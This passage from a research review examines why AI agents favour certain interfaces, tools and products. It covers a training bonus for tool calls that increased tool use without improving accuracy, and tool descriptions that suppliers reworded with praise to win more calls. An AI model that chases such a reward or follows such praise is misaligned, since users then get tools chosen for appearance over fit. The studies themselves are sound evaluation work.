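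At the steps where the bonus applied, it added 0.1 to the signal, while the part that came from success or failure was typically about 0.07 in size. The bonus did not depend on whether the task succeeded, so the model was in effect rewarded for choosing the structured interface whether or not that helped the user.

Within 23 rounds of training on 24 tasks, the model's rate of tool use on spreadsheets rose from 0.03 to 0.33. The increase persisted when the researchers removed the randomness from the model's choices. But its accuracy did not improve on the 48 tasks held back for testing.

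The reason was that the calls often did the wrong thing, even though 98% to 100% of them ran without error. None of the 23 find-and-replace calls that used a search pattern had the intended effect, and neither did any of the 16 calls to convert a file's format. When a pattern matched nothing, the server still returned a success message, like the ServiceNow server that returned a success code after changing nothing. An agent that trusts such messages will overestimate its chance of success with tools and choose them too often.

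Fan and colleagues also tried to encourage tool use by training the model on its own better attempts and by putting more documentation in the prompt. Both methods increased tool use without improving accuracy.

Training can therefore easily make a model prefer tools without making it any better at using them. A developer who rewards tool calls for their own sake could create a legibility bias. Training also seems to cause the opposite habit of leaving tools unused. Fan and colleagues think their model kept using the screen because its training hadn't taught it to take the more efficient route. Hu and colleagues similarly point to a shortage of training examples that mix screen actions with tool calls.

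### Teaching an agent when to switch

Hu and colleagues set out to create those examples from 10,000 recorded tasks in which agents had used only the screen. They had a language model invent tools that could replace parts of the recordings. A tool for opening a browser's language settings, for example, might replace several clicks. They then mixed calls to these tools with the original clicks to show an agent switching between tools and the screen.

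Their model, ToolCUA, learned from these examples before practising on a desktop with real tools. During practice, a successful attempt earned extra reward if it used a tool on a task where one would help, or used none on a task where none would. It also earned more for taking fewer steps. A failed attempt could earn neither of these rewards, though it could earn Fan and colleagues' bonus.

ToolCUA started from Qwen3-VL-8B, the small model in the last row of the table above. Training raised its accuracy from 28.2% to 46.9%. Much of this improvement did not depend on tools, since a version that Hu and colleagues trained only on screen actions reached 42.1%. The finished model also scored 3.9 points higher with tools than without them, whereas the original scored slightly lower with them.

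Some of the practice tasks came directly from OSWorld, on which the main test is also based, so a fairer measure is a set of tasks spanning several applications that Hu and colleagues kept out of the practice stage. Accuracy on those tasks rose from 9.8% to 23.9%. On a set of Windows tasks, ToolCUA gained 2.8 points from having tools, while the original model lost 1.2.

The examples seem to have mattered as much as the reward. When Hu and colleagues left out the examples but kept the reward for appropriate tool use, the model made almost no tool calls for most of its practice. A model that doesn't try tools can't earn a reward for using them well, which would explain the result.

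Even after training, ToolCUA used a tool in only a third of its successes on tasks where one would help. Its accuracy was still close to that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which used tools in 84% of such successes, and it took fewer steps on average (14.9 against 19.1). It seems an agent can work efficiently without using tools everywhere reviewers think they would help.

Hu and colleagues also report that tools made several stronger models worse. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 47.7% to 43.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 61.9% to 48.4%. These falls deserve little weight, because the scores without tools came from the OSWorld project's published runs and the scores with tools from Hu and colleagues' own. Jia and colleagues, who used the same set-up for both conditions, found that tools helped Claude Sonnet 4. The two papers report nearly the same score for that model with tools and differ mainly on its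 score without them.

### Newer models lean in different directions

Desktop agents have become much better since these models came out. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) reports a 79.5% success rate on a 361-task version of OSWorld for an agent that can combine screen actions with typed commands. But the frontier models of late 2026 still differ widely in which kind of interface they favour.

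Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Computer Use*, gave four models three ways to operate the same desktop. They could write code and commands, read and operate applications through the accessibility tree, or look at screenshots and use the mouse and keyboard. The second column shows how the models divided their calls between the last two:

| Model | Share through the accessibility tree | Average task score |
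|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 65.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 68% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51% | 67.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6% | 71.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 almost never used the accessibility tree and still had the second-highest score. It switched channel after only one of its 55 errors, while the other three models switched after between 25% and 37% of theirs.

Claude used screenshots or the mouse on 158 of the 361 tasks, fewer than any other model, and must have done most of the rest with code and commands, which are also structured. It favoured the screen when it chose to operate an application directly. Each model also ran in a different harness (the software that passes a model its instructions and carries out its actions), which may explain some of the variation.

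GPT-5.4's preference for the accessibility tree looks sensible. Its score fell by 2.8 points without the tree but barely changed without screenshots and the mouse, and it took more steps in both cases. Wang and colleagues didn't repeat this test with Claude, so it isn't clear whether Claude's choice hurt its performance.

Instructions also affected which channel GPT-5.4 chose. When it was given a short guide to the three channels, its mouse and keyboard actions fell from 4.96 to 1.97 per task. Some products rely on the same effect when they tell agents to try connectors first.

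GPT-5.5 favours typed commands more strongly. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 114 long tasks that require both commands and the screen, such as spotting a fault in a running game and then correcting its code. GPT-5.5 had a dedicated screenshot tool, but it took screenshots by typed command 2.2 times as often as it used the tool. It also used scripts to control the mouse and keyboard. The pictures and clicks were much the same either way, so this habit alone might do little harm.

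The habit did more harm in some failed tasks. Among the runs they inspected by hand, Li and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the failures to poor planning or poor choice of tools, including cases where agents kept to commands and did not use the screen tools. Relying on commands was a serious mistake on these tasks, because agents with only commands completed at most 3.5% of them. It would not have been a serious mistake on the original OSWorld tasks, where an agent that used only commands and never saw the screen was about as accurate as one that saw it, and needed about half as many steps.

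The newest model in these studies, GPT-6 Astra, worked mainly through the screen in *RecreationWorld* (2026). This is weak evidence about its preferences, because each task was to rebuild an application after exploring a running copy, and the agent had to look at the screen to learn what to build.

Agents can also ignore the interface that an experimenter assigns them. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared MCP tools with typed commands on a software task, and only six of 21 runs used the attached MCP tools exclusively. Experimenters therefore need to check whether an agent used the structured interface they gave it.

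Familiarity may explain some of these leanings. Li and colleagues ran the same models with the same screen tools in different harnesses. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 41.2% of tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code but 13.2% in OpenAI's Codex, while GPT-5.5 passed 35.1% in Codex and 14.9% in Claude Code. Wang and colleagues only renamed and rearranged the mouse and keyboard actions to match each company's conventions. Claude Opus 5.5 made about half as many formatting errors with Claude-style actions, while GPT-5.4 made about four times as many with Claude-style actions as with OpenAI-style ones. A model's chance of success depends partly on whether the interface resembles familiar ones, so a well-structured but unfamiliar tool may be a worse choice than a cluttered screen.

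## Choosing among tools that do the same job

A model can strongly prefer one tool to another even when both are well structured, work equally well, and differ only in their descriptions and positions in the list. Experiments on such choices show what makes one structured option look easier to use than another, but they can't show whether agents favour APIs over web pages.

An agent usually chooses a tool near the end of a short series of steps. An agent that needs a weather forecast, for example, may have access to a marketplace with thousands of tools, too many for their descriptions to fit in the model's prompt. A search system therefore retrieves a shortlist, often the tools whose descriptions are closest in meaning to the request. The agent's software puts their descriptions and schemas into the prompt, and the model picks one without seeing the tools' code. Most of the experiments below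 start with a shortlist already in the prompt.

### Equal tools, unequal shares

In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how evenly models divide their calls among tools that do the same job. They formed ten groups of five APIs from the RapidAPI marketplace, such as five that forecast the weather. GPT-4 flagged any API that didn't do the same task as the rest of its group, and the researchers then checked the groups by hand. For each group, they prepared 100 requests that any of the five tools could answer. They gave each model every request five times, rotating the list of tools so that each came first once.

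The measure of bias is the distance between the model's choices and an equal split:

δ = ½ · Σ |P_i − 1/K|

K is the number of tools, P_i is the share of choices that went to tool i, and Σ adds up the differences for all the tools. If one of five tools gets 60% of the choices and the others get 10% each, δ is ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.4, so 40% of the choices would have to move to give every tool an equal share. The same calculation for places in the list gives the position bias. With five tools, either number can range from 0 to 0.8.

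Across seven models, tool bias ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 and position bias from 0.17 to 0.50. The combined score, the average of the two, ranged from 0.25 for Qwen3 235B to 0.38 for GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. These biases are larger than the scores may suggest, because even a model that always took the first tool in the list would have a combined score of only 0.4. Its position bias would be 0.8, but its tool bias would be zero because every tool comes first equally often.

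Most of the models had similar favourites, and in some groups one tool got about ten times as many calls as another. The best predictor of a tool's share of calls was how close its description was in meaning to the request. But even combined with six other features, such as description length and number of parameters, it explained less than 40% of the variation for every model.

Familiarity seems to matter too. Blankenstein and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, extra training on text full of references to one language-identification API. The API's share of the model's choices rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, which was still less than an equal share.

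This measure counts any departure from equal shares as bias. That makes sense for suppliers, who often earn money per call, but a user loses nothing if a model always picks the same one of five identical tools. Tools that do the same job may also differ in speed and price. A model that always chose the better of two weather services would get the highest possible score for tool bias.

The proposed remedy has the same limitation. A smaller model lists the tools that can do the job, and the software picks one at random. This cut GPT-4.1 mini's combined score from 0.380 to 0.094. In a separate test, 99.6% of the tools the smaller model listed were suitable, and it listed 89% of all the suitable ones. Random choice is fair to suppliers, but if one of five suitable tools is better than the rest, the user gets it only a fifth of the time.

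### Changing one field at a time

Real tools differ in many ways at once, so it's hard to tell which difference mattered from how often each is chosen. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, built sets of tools that differed in only one field: the server name, the tool name, the tool description or the parameter schema.

A collection of 367,174 MCP tools contained 169 records of tools called "send_email", with 78 different sets of parameters between them. Many of these tools also had similar descriptions, so the parameters in their schemas were often the clearest difference.

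The experiment covered five tasks: sending an email, getting the weather, placing an order, reporting an issue in a software project, and opening a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project's code). Each task had 50 requests, none of which named a tool or server. The models were GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus.

Every field had two versions. For names and schemas, one version was more common among real tools. For descriptions, one version only stated what the tool did, and the other also explained its parameters. The model saw two, three or five candidates, and Li and colleagues rotated their order so that each appeared in each position equally often. They recorded which tool the model called but didn't run the tools.

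To separate the effect of the changed field from the effect of position, they used a conditional logit, a statistical model of choices from a set:

Pr(Y = i | q, C) = exp(β·x_i + γ_i) / Σ_j exp(β·x_j + γ_j)

The left side is the probability that the model picks the tool in place i, given the request q and the ordered list of candidates C. Y is the place of the tool it picks. On the right, x_i is 1 if the tool in place i has the more common or fuller version of the field, and 0 if it has the other version. β measures how strongly the model favours the more common or fuller version, and γ_i measures the advantage of being in place i instead of last. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in brackets. The sum in the denominator runs over all the candidates, so the probabilities add up to 1.

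The median effect of the parameter schema was 3.82. Since e^3.82 is about 46, a tool with the favoured schema has about 46 times the odds of a tool with the other one. Suppose a model chooses between one favoured tool and two plain ones, and position has no effect. Each plain tool has a weight of e^0 = 1, so the model picks the favoured tool with probability 46 / (46 + 1 + 1), or about 96%. If the favoured tool comes last and a plain tool in first place gets a position effect of 2, that plain tool's weight rises to e^2, or about 7.4, but the model still picks the favoured tool about 84% of the time.

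The other fields had weaker effects. The table covers the trials with three candidates, and its last column repeats the calculation for one favoured tool and two plain ones without a position effect:

| Changed field | Estimates clearly different from zero | Median size of those | Chance of picking the favoured tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter schema | 23 of 28 | 3.82 | 96% |
| Description | 21 of 30 | 1.72 | 74% |
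| Server name | 19 of 29 | 1.48 | 69% |
| Tool name | 6 of 29 | 0.84 | 54% |

The medians leave out estimates that weren't clearly different from zero, but this probably doesn't exaggerate the effect for schemas. The schema median omits seven of the 30 combinations of model and task (counting the two phrasings of the pull requests separately). In six of them, the model's choices were so consistent that the formula couldn't give a precise estimate. In the seventh, DeepSeek had no clear preference when placing orders.

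A better reason for caution is that the schema and name changes weren't equally large. Renaming an input from "to" to "recipient_id" may change its apparent meaning more than renaming a tool from "place_order" to "create_order". The table shows that schemas can matter a great deal but doesn't prove they always matter more than names.

When there were only two candidates, models often chose by position. When two tools for placing an order differed only in their names, all five models took the first one in at least 92% of trials. A difference in schema sometimes outweighed position. GPT-5.4 mini chose the order tool with the favoured schema in 97% of two-tool trials, but Gemini did so in only 44%. Shopping agents also respond to position, though they don't always favour the first option.

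### What the models read in a schema

The clearest results come from small changes to the email tool. When one of two otherwise identical tools had a recipient field named "recipient_id" instead of "to", the five models picked that tool in only 1% to 10% of trials. They picked it in 35% to 51% of trials when the field was named "receiver". "Receiver" never appeared in the requests, so the models weren't simply choosing the tool whose field name matched the user's words.

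Li and colleagues suggest that "recipient_id" looks like a request for an identifier, such as a customer number, rather than the email address the user has given. A further test supports this. When both tools had the same short description of each field, the preference for "to" largely disappeared, and the models picked the tool that used it in 50% to 60% of trials.

Models also tended to prefer separate fields to grouped ones. In the issue-reporting task, one version of the tool had separate fields for the project's owner, the project, the title and the text. The other had a single field that accepted any collection of labelled values. When given three candidate tools, every model picked one with separate fields in at least 93% of trials.

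The preference also depended on how the user phrased the request. For pull requests, one schema had separate fields for the owner and the project, and the other combined them in a single field, as in "cedar-labs/web-dashboard". When the request gave the two names separately, all five models favoured separate fields. When it gave the combined form, that preference fell by about half or more for four of them, and Qwen switched to favouring the single field (β fell from 6.05 to −1.01).

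An explicit requirement could override position. Only one of two email tools had an optional field for copying in another person. When the request didn't mention a copy, the five models picked the tool with this field in 45% to 63% of trials and mostly took whichever tool came first. When the request asked for a copy, all five picked the tool with the field in every valid trial, even when it came second.

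### Bias or a fair reading of fit?

These results suggest that models use the schema to judge whether a tool fits the request. This can be sensible, because the model has no record of how well either tool works. If one tool needs an input that the model may not be able to supply, that is a good reason to expect a lower chance of success. The preference for "to" over "recipient_id" is therefore understandable, even though both fields were meant to take an email address.

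This kind of caution clearly helps in some cases. In *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) planted tools that looked useful but required an access key the agent didn't have. Six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called such a tool in an average of 0.8% of the tasks where one was present, compared with 25% and 29% for two much smaller models.

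The preference for separate fields is harder to justify. It made sense in the issue-reporting task, where the single field didn't list the values it needed, so the model would have had to guess them. But in the ordering task, both versions listed the same three inputs (customer, item and quantity), and the grouped version only nested them one level deeper. Four of the five models still tended to choose the separate fields in the three-tool trials.

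Evidence from working tools suggests that such grouping does little harm. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, rewrote a set of tools in many equivalent ways and gave models the same 2,748 tasks with each version. Putting a tool's inputs inside a single object left every model close to its original success rate. Qwen3-4B, for example, succeeded on 77% of tasks with either version. If the models in the ordering task are similarly capable, their preference for separate fields gave the user almost no benefit.

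Grouping can cause problems in a larger tool, however. When Liu and colleagues merged all the functions in a subject area into one tool and also nested its inputs, success rates fell by 19 to 73 percentage points, depending on the model. A habit of avoiding nested inputs would therefore help with only some tools.

Such a habit becomes harmful when the better tool has the awkward schema, and one test by Li and colleagues comes close to this. The user asked for an email to be copied to someone, which only one of the two email tools could do, and the researchers renamed that tool's "to" field "recipient_id". Gemini and Qwen still picked the capable tool in every valid trial, but GPT, Claude and DeepSeek picked it in only 53% to 67% and otherwise chose the tool that couldn't send copies.

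This looks like legibility bias, but it could also be a mistaken estimate of p. A model that thought "recipient_id" would reject an email address might reasonably prefer to send the message without the copy. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations because it didn't measure the models' estimates of p. Either way, some users would not get the copy they asked for.

A model that judges fit from the schema can also end up using a tool that does the wrong job. In *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (2026), Liu, Lin and colleagues describe a user who asks whether a game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation store. The model should not call the only available tool, which checks Nintendo Switch games, but the tool has fields for a title and a region, and the request supplies both.

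Five small models made this kind of mistake in 11% to 42% of cases. With requests and tools paired at random, the inputs rarely matched and the error rate was below 0.2%. Adding more matching inputs raised the error rate to as much as 90%, and replacing a matching input with one the request didn't supply lowered it sharply. Inputs that match the request can therefore lead these models to overlook what the tool does.

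In their experiment, Li and colleagues switched off the models' thinking modes where they could and set Gemini's to its minimum, so the models had little opportunity to work out that the tools were equivalent. An agent that reasons before it acts might notice this more often.

Reasoning doesn't reliably remove such preferences. The models in *BiasBusters* wrote a short explanation before each choice and still heavily favoured some tools and positions. *ToolSearcher* (2026) compared three general-purpose models with thinking on and off and found that thinking didn't improve their choice of tools overall. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), step-by-step reasoning strengthened position bias in all four small models tested and reversed its direction in one. None of these comparisons isolated the parameter schema, so it is unclear how much of the preference for certain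 schemas would remain after reasoning.

### Rewording a tool's description

Suppliers write their own tool descriptions and can get more calls by rewording them. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered models two copies of the same tool and edited the description of one. When they added a single sentence claiming that the tool was effective and should be prioritised, both GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B made more than seven times as many correct calls to the edited copy as to the original. With several edits combined, the ratio was more than eleven to one.

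Making a tool's description more accurate can also make a model more likely to choose it. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected ten groups of five real MCP servers that did the same job. In each group they corrected and completed one server's description and left the other four alone. GPT-4o mini picked the improved server for 72% of requests, compared with the 20% expected by chance. This preference may be good for users, since a model with accurate instructions is more likely to call a tool correctly, but the experiment measured only which server the model picked.

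Praise that contains no facts can lead a model to choose a tool that can't do the job. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested two small models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, and describes the results as provisional. Such praise raised a tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points. In some trials, the praised tool had a numerical limit that was too low for the task, such as three recipients for an email to 120 people. Nano chose these tools 16% of the time without praise and 51% with it, while mini's rate rose from 0% to 21%. But neither model picked a praised tool that didn't cover the region or language the user needed.

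Inflated claims can mislead larger models too. Anand and Chattaraj added tools whose descriptions advertised extra power that the tasks didn't need. The six larger models called such a tool in an average of 22% of the tasks where one was present. GPT-4.1 did so in 58%, while Claude Opus 4.8 rarely did.

Wang also put each tool's limits in labelled fields and removed the sales text, which raised nano's choice of the capable tool from 49% to 88%. Much of the gain came from weakening the effect of the praise, since nano chose correctly 84% of the time when the limits were in ordinary sentences without praise. Both tools had the same labelled fields, so their limits became easier to compare without either tool becoming easier to read than the other.

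## Shopping and booking agents shown pages, pictures and data

Products differ in price and quality, so shopping experiments can measure how much an agent will give up by favouring a product for its position. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed agents the same products as a web page and as structured data. A product's position strongly affected its chances of being chosen in both formats, so structured data alone doesn't make an agent's choices sound.

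### How a shuffled shop separates causes

The team's mock shop, ACES (Agentic e-CommercE Simulator), sells eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, with eight real Amazon listings for each. The agent sees all eight listings in one screenshot, in two rows of four, with their titles, prices, average ratings and numbers of reviews. The researchers prompt the agent to make a good choice for a typical person, and it names one product to buy. Everything comes from one shop, so a preference for particular shops can't affect the results.

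In an ordinary shop, a watch might sell well because it is at the top of the page, has the best rating or is cheap, and all three may be true at once. ACES separates these causes by randomising them. The researchers generated 500 versions of each category, and in each one they shuffled the positions and randomly changed every product's price, rating and number of reviews. Most prices moved by less than about a third. They also randomly assigned three tags: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (an endorsement from the shop) and a warning that only a few were left. If agents pick products more often from the top row, the row itself must be the cause, because better products were no more likely to be there.

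The analysis uses a conditional logit, like the experiments on tool schemas. Here the score for product j is:

U_j = position + tags + β_p · ln(price) + β_r · rating + β_n · ln(reviews) + θ_j

Each position and tag adds a fixed amount to the score, ln is the natural logarithm, and the β terms measure how strongly the model responds to price, rating and number of reviews. θ_j combines everything about the product that stayed constant, including its brand, title and picture. The experiment can therefore measure the effect of a position or a tag, but not the effect of the pictures.

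These effects can be expressed as price differences. If a feature adds b to a product's score, the seller could multiply the price by exp(b / |β_p|) without losing sales. For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row adds 1.224 and β_p is −1.623, so a product in the top row could cost about 2.13 times as much as the same product in the bottom row and sell equally well.

### Position, price and endorsements

Being in the top row offset a price increase of 113% with Claude Sonnet 4, 91% with GPT-4.1 and 17% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two larger figures are rough, because few of the random price changes were as big as a doubling. GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the first column, Claude the two in the middle and Gemini the two on the right. The assumption that a shop puts its best products first, which an agent might reasonably make, wouldn't explain why each model favoured a different part of the row.

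The other effects mostly went in sensible directions. All three models preferred products that were cheaper, better rated and more widely reviewed. For a product with a 10% chance of selection, the other changes had these effects:

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating rises by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
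| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

In a real shop, an endorsement may be good evidence of quality, so a model isn't necessarily wrong to give it some weight. The tag in ACES carried no information about quality, but the agent couldn't have known that. Favouring a product for its position is harder to defend, particularly since prompting agents to ignore position made little difference to Claude or GPT-4.1.

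### The same products as a list of data

Allouah and colleagues then replaced the page with a ranked list in JSON, a common text format for labelled data. Each product had a number, title, price, rating, review count and a true-or-false field for each tag, but no picture. They varied the products in the same way as before.

Position still affected which product the models chose. Claude's odds of choosing a product were about 7.5 times as high when it came first as when it came last. For GPT-4.1 the ratio was 2.9. Gemini favoured the third position, where a product's odds of being chosen were about twice those in the last. A December 2025 revision by Allouah and colleagues still reports strong position biases that persist in text-only interfaces.

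The raw effects for the page and the list aren't directly comparable, because every effect in a conditional logit looks larger when choices are less random. Converting them into prices mostly solves this problem. The published estimates imply the following price multiples, where 2.0 means that the favoured product could cost twice as much and still sell equally well:

| Model | Best position v. worst, page | Best position v. worst, list | "Overall Pick", page | "Overall Pick", list |
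|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.5 |

The list weakened the effect of position but strengthened the effect of the endorsement. GPT-4.1 also penalised sponsored products much more heavily in the list, where a product needed a price cut of about 53% to offset its sponsored tag, compared with 14% on the page. One plausible reason is that a field marked "true" is harder to overlook than a small badge in a screenshot. If so, structured data gives more influence to any fact that has its own field, regardless of how relevant it is.

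The format may not be the only cause, because the prompts differed too. On the page, the agent had to explain its reasoning before choosing, whereas in the list version it had to give the product's number before its reason, which left it less room to compare products. The team's slides also show a list prompt that includes an instruction to consider "any special tags or offers", which is missing from the prompt printed in the paper. If the agents received that instruction, it could account for much of the stronger response to endorsements. Gemini's list results are also less certain, because they come from 800 trials, compared with 4,000 for each of the other two models.

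Telling the agent what the user wanted helped more than warning it about position. With the list, the warning alone barely changed Claude's preference for the first product. Adding to the prompt that the user was price-sensitive reduced the value Claude placed on the first position to about 20% of the price, and almost eliminated GPT-4.1's preference for it. The endorsement also lost most of its influence. Users who care about price can avoid much of this bias by saying so, but few will know they need to.

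In both versions, the agent saw all eight products in a trial in the same form, so it never had to choose between a lamp in a data feed and a better lamp on a web page. A test for legibility bias would have to show some of the products in a trial as data and the others as pages.

The page was also fairly simple, with no forms or pop-ups and every fact the agent needed on one screen. Allouah and colleagues list other simplifications in their slides: the agent didn't scroll, read reviews or go back and forth between products, and it only had to state its choice. The chance of success, p, and the cost of access, c, were therefore the same for every product. This makes the position effects harder to justify, since the agent saved no effort by taking a product from the top row. But the experiment can't show how agents respond when one product is harder to reach than another.

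### Newer models and simpler mistakes

Allouah and colleagues also gave agents choices with one right answer. In these tests, eight listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or had a slightly higher rating. The failure rates for several generations of models were:

| Model | Missed a 1% discount | Missed a rating 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 6.7% |
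| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Newer models usually did better, but Claude Sonnet 4 missed the higher rating about four times as often as its predecessor. The models' explanations suggest two causes. Some models treated all the products as identical, apparently because they missed the difference. Others identified the difference but still chose another product, on the grounds that the lower price might be a display error or that the "standard" one was safer. Clean data might prevent the first kind of mistake, but it wouldn't prevent the second.

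An upgrade can also change a model's preferences without improving them. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final release, a slight disadvantage for the top row became a clear advantage. One fitness watch's share of sales fell by 25 percentage points, although nothing about the watch had changed. In a later poster with the same title, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues present results for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, and again describe position effects that differ between models.

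Reasoning may reduce these effects. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models at different levels of reasoning effort. Position affected the agents' final choice mainly at lower effort. The effects measured in ACES may therefore be larger than those in a late-2026 agent that reasons for longer before it buys.

Wadi and Ma's agents also had to decide which listings to inspect, a step that ACES leaves out. They inspected more listings than human shoppers do and were less deterred by a low rank. But they were least likely to inspect listings in the middle of the ranking, so they could miss a good product there without comparing it with others. More reasoning reduced this mid-ranking penalty in every model that showed it. The study tested ranking position rather than interface structure, but agents may also skip options with messy interfaces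 at this stage.

### A better title for the same product

A seller often can't control where its product appears, but it can rewrite the title. Allouah and colleagues tested the effect of doing so by choosing one product at random in each category and asking GPT-4.1, acting for the seller, to improve its title. They gave GPT-4.1 a screenshot of the page, a list of the product's features and the sales of all eight products, and told it not to invent features. They then ran 200 trials with the old title and 200 with the new one, using the same shuffled positions for both.

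The new titles raised the product's share of sales by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. In 18 of the 24 combinations of category and buyer, the change was not statistically significant. The other six had gains of 9.0 to 23.6 points, which together account for about 90% of the total gain. With Claude as the buyer, the combined gain in two categories was larger than the total for all eight, so the other six new titles must have had a small net loss.

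One of the successes was a desk mat that doubles as a mouse pad. Its old title began with "Leather Desk Pad Protector" and then listed several overlapping names for the product. The new title put the size, the material and the words "Non-Slip Waterproof" near the front. The mat, its price and its picture stayed the same, but its share rose by 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 as the buyer, and by about 5 points with Claude and 2 with Gemini.

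This is the closest ACES comes to legibility bias. The new title made the mat easier to understand but didn't change the mat itself, and one buyer, GPT-4.1, chose it far more often. If the mat was already a good choice, though, the title may have corrected an earlier mistake. ACES doesn't measure which desk mat is best for the user, so it can't show whether the agent gained useful information or was swayed by the wording alone. The gain might also shrink if every seller rewrote its titles, which the experiment didn't test.

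### A hotel offer inside a picture

Some information never reaches an agent as text. A hotel may put its discount, its location and a "book now" message into a single banner image. An agent that reads only the page's code or accessibility tree may learn little more than that an image is there. An agent that looks at screenshots can read the words, but it still has to work out which hotel they describe and what to click.

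Stöckl and Nitu (2025), in *Are AI Agents Interacting with Online Ads?*, tested this on a mock German-language hotel-booking site. A banner at the top advertised Boutique Hotel L'Amour in Paris, with a Valentine's discount and a champagne reception. The hotel also appeared in the ordinary listings below. In one version of the site the banner's words were text, and in another they were part of a picture with a clickable button on top.

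GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash operated the site through Browser Use, an open-source tool that gives a model a structured outline of each page. Each model attempted ten tasks ten times on both versions. Most tasks were vague requests, such as one for a romantic holiday. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works mainly from screenshots, did the same tasks on the text version.

Stöckl and Nitu conclude that text generally steers agents better than words in images, with Gemini as an exception. Clicks on the banner support this. When the text became a picture, they fell from 59 to 27 for Claude and from 59 to 18 for GPT-4o, and rose from 29 to 47 for Gemini. But agents could also pick the hotel from the ordinary listings. Adding those choices gives a different result:

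| Model | Chose the banner's hotel, text | Chose the banner's hotel, picture | Used the banner, text | Used the banner, picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 of 78 (76%) | 51 of 72 (71%) | 80% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 59 of 90 (66%) | 21 of 87 (24%) | 64% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32 of 43 (74%) | 56 of 70 (80%) | 53% | 57% |

The first two columns of figures leave out runs in which the agent didn't settle on one hotel. The last two show the share of all runs in which the agent clicked the banner or repeated information found only in it.

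Only GPT-4o chose the hotel less often. Claude clicked the banner about half as often, but it picked the same hotel from the listings 24 times and cited the banner as a reason, so it had read the picture. Gemini chose the hotel more often mainly because it reached a decision more often; the hotel's share of its decisions changed little. The picture did confuse Gemini, however. In 16% of runs it clicked the button, immediately abandoned that path and chose in some other way.

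Losing the text seems to have harmed GPT-4o's choices in one task, which asked for a hotel in Paris. GPT-4o chose L'Amour in all ten runs with the text banner, but in only three with the picture. In the other seven, it chose a different French hotel, Château Romance & Spa. With the picture, Claude still chose L'Amour every time and Gemini chose it nine times out of ten. L'Amour's ordinary listing hadn't changed, so GPT-4o apparently relied on the banner for a fact it could have checked further down the page.

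Another test suggests that agents can use words in a picture. The researchers added a Valentine's Day message to the image in a sponsored listing for Château Romance & Spa. The four agents had booked this hotel in one of 80 runs of the two Valentine's tasks before the change, and they booked it in 25 afterwards. Operator made 12 of those 25 bookings, Claude eight, GPT-4o three and Gemini two. Operator's higher count fits with its reliance on screenshots, though each agent had only 20 runs.

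The study is small, and all of its models are long out of date. Each agent's 100 runs on each version of the site came from only ten requests. Because the banner always advertised the same hotel, L'Amour, its effect can't be separated from the appeal of the hotel itself. ACES avoided this problem by moving its tags around at random. Stöckl and Nitu also write that agents prioritise structured data such as price and availability, but their experiment compared text with pictures and didn't test this. Its clearest result about price is that agents asked for something cheap chose the cheapest hotel, at €139 a night, in 90% to 100% of runs, whichever banner they saw.

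Moving to structured data can also remove information. The ACES list had no pictures, and Allouah and colleagues accept that real services will need to include them. Cherep, Ma and colleagues report on the website for *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2026) that edited product images changed the choices of models that can process images. If an agent chooses a lamp from a feed without pictures, an attractive lamp loses its main advantage over a plain one with the same price and rating, even though the agent can read both entries.

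## When a worse item from a preferred source wins

An agent may pass over a better item because of the website it comes from. Song, Park and colleagues found this in live web searches with 12 models (*Source Preference in the Wild*, 2026). Their study is the closest existing test of whether agents reject better options, but its sources differed in name and content, not in how the agent read them.

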